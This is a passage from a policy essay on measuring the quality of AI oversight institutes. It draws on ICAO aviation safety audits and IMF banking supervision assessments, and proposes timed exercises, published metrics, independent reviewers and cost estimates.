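Since 1999, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited how governments oversee aviation safety. Its auditors use a standard list of questions, which had 790 items in the 2022 to 2024 edition. A country's score is the share of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer, and missing evidence counts against the country. For example, a country with 480 satisfactory answers to 700 applicable questions would score about 69%.

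The questions cover eight parts of an oversight system, from having an aviation law to resolving safety problems. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives average scores for 159 countries, including these:

| Part of the system | 2014 | 2024 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% | +4.4 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | +14.7 |
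| Continuing inspections | 58.6% | 63.1% | +4.5 |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% | +2.0 |

In aviation safety, countries scored best on having a law and worst on resolving the safety problems they found. The gap was much wider in western and central Africa, where the average was 82.6% for aviation law and 35.7% for resolving safety problems. The score for law was above the world average, so counting aviation laws would have placed the region ahead of most others.

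The large improvement in staffing suggests that governments can build expertise when somebody keeps checking for it. But better staffing led to only a small improvement in resolving problems, at least within ten years. An AI institute could likewise hire excellent testers and become only slightly better at resolving problems.

ICAO's audits also detect decline, which a count of aviation authorities would miss. Across 89 repeat audits, 50 scores rose by an average of 21 points and 39 fell by an average of 15. Some of this movement may come from changes to the questions.

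The overall score gives every question equal weight, so a government can make up for poor inspections with good paperwork. A similar score for AI oversight would share this weakness. ICAO partly corrects for it with a separate score for licensing, inspecting and resolving problems, the three parts that involve doing the work. Its experts can also check corrections to laws and procedures remotely, but they have to visit to confirm most changes in practice.

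It is difficult to say how much safer the audits have made flying. Fatal accidents have fallen since the programme began, but ICAO attributes this partly to the programme and partly to better technology and other measures.

### What assessors found in banking

There is more evidence in banking that such assessments measure something important. The IMF and World Bank assess countries against the main international standard for bank supervision, published by the Basel Committee. *Good Supervision* (Adrian, Moretti and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 60 of these assessments, from 2012 to June 2023. Countries least often met the principle on supervisors' independence, accountability, resources and legal protection. Insufficient independence was the most common weakness, followed by a lack of resources.

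Countries that did better on that principle, and on another about supervisors' mandate and powers, tended to have less fragile banks. Counts of AI institutes lack this kind of check against an outcome people care about. The correlation doesn't prove that better supervision made the banks safer, since well-run countries may have both.

Adrian and colleagues distinguish a supervisor's ability to act from its will to act. About a third of the countries had meaningful weaknesses in their rules for making banks correct problems. In a fifth, supervisors acted slowly, for reasons that included complicated procedures and the risk that another authority would reverse the decision.

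The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows why supervisors' willingness to act matters. The bank's American supervisors had identified several of its weaknesses, but they left the bank to fix them and did not increase the pressure when it failed to. An inventory of the supervisors' staff and powers would have looked good. The IMF's assessors came closer to the real problem in 2020, when they warned that American banks often took too long to deal with supervisors' concerns. They asked for clearer rules on when to get tougher, but nobody acted on the warning in time.

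### Exercises and response times

Audits of AI overseers could include a practical exercise. Organisers would hide a dangerous ability or a security flaw in a model, give the model to an institute's testers, and time each step. They would record whether the testers found the problem, how long they took to tell someone with legal power, and whether that person could have stopped a release the same week. The exercise would test the staff, their access and the connection between agencies at once.

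The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it covered had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It identified cross-border exercises as another clear gap.

Real incidents provide the same information when somebody publishes the times. In its July 2026 incident, the UK institute took about three days to detect the problem but only about an hour to stop the tests. A single figure of three days would have hidden that the institute responded well once it had detected the problem, even though it was poor at detecting it.

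Response times can mislead too. An overseer can improve its average by handling many trivial reports quickly, and nobody can time the response to an incident that nobody noticed. Exercises solve this second problem, because the organisers know what they hid and when. But staff who know an exercise is coming will be unusually alert, so at least some exercises should be unannounced.

A planted flaw also tests only for things the organisers thought of. To estimate how many flaws testers miss in general, two teams can examine the same model independently. Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably finds about half of all flaws, and its 15 would be about half of a total of 30. The teams found 25 between them, so both would have missed about five. The true number missed is probably higher,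 because some flaws are hard for everyone to find.

### What governments and companies would have to publish

Most of the measures need only a few published numbers. The sensitive details behind them could go to a trusted reviewer in confidence:

| Subject | Publish | Show only to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Numbers by skill, vacancies and departures | Names and samples of work |
| Money | Yearly spending on salaries, computing and contractors | Spending on classified work |
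| Access | For each model, the dates, the type of access and any refused requests | Access agreements and plans for unreleased models |
| Findings | Number by severity, share fixed and time taken | Flaws that are still open, and the test questions |
| Powers and their use | Legal powers, formal actions and outcomes | Open investigations |
| Pressure | Rules on appointments, funding and publication | Staff complaints and drafts that officials changed |

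Governments would supply most of this. Companies would need to publish the dates and type of access for each model, and confirm which flaws they had fixed. If the developer and the tester both publish the dates, outsiders can spot disagreements. Checking companies' accounts is important because self-assessment is the main form of evaluation in the AI rules of 11 of the 17 jurisdictions where Schwab and colleagues found any provisions on evaluation.

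Choosing a reviewer is difficult. A national audit office could examine a government institute, but it may not have anyone who understands frontier models. Experts from another country's institute would understand the work but might not be allowed to see classified tests. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, which could help supply reviewers whom companies don't pay. The reviewer should publish a summary that includes anything they asked to see and were refused.

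Organizations that review others need to be reviewed too. When outside experts examined the IAEA's internal safety regulator, they told the agency to check whether the regulator had enough staff and money, and to consider formalizing the regulator's independence.

### What better measurement would cost

Publishing the basic figures would take little work, because institutes already have payrolls and accounts, and testers can log the dates of their access in minutes. Rechecking repairs would take more time, but a good tester should be doing that anyway.

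Full assessments take more money and expert time. In 2014 the IMF was carrying out 14 to 16 financial assessments a year for $13 million to $15 million, or roughly $1 million each. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports that an IAEA team of 20 experts spent two weeks reviewing it in 2010. That is 40 weeks of expert time, on top of the NRC's own preparation. The team made 2 recommendations and 20 suggestions, and five experts came back in 2014 to follow up.

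Assessing all ten members of the international network of AI institutes once every five years would cost about $2 million a year, at $1 million per assessment. Five years is too long for AI, though it is the usual interval for assessing the most important financial systems. The UK institute was founded, renamed and moved to another department in less than three years. Assessing each member every two years would cost about $5 million a year, roughly 5% of the combined budgets of the four network members with usable figures. Inflation since 2014 and the need for secure facilities would raise the cost, but the small size of most institutes would lower it.

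Follow-up visits are worth paying for because problems often persist. An IAEA team that returned to the UK found that the country had strengthened its nuclear regulation but still had trouble recruiting, according to World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds* (2024).

Getting governments to consent may be harder than finding the money. Graded assessments against the banking standard are voluntary for every country, as the IMF's *2024 Revised Basel Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision* notes, and governments can decide whether to publish the detailed results. ICAO postponed ten audits and other activities between 2022 and 2024 at countries' request. Governments with weak AI oversight would have the most reason to refuse or delay, so the organisers of AI oversight assessments should publish a list of every country they invited and how it replied.
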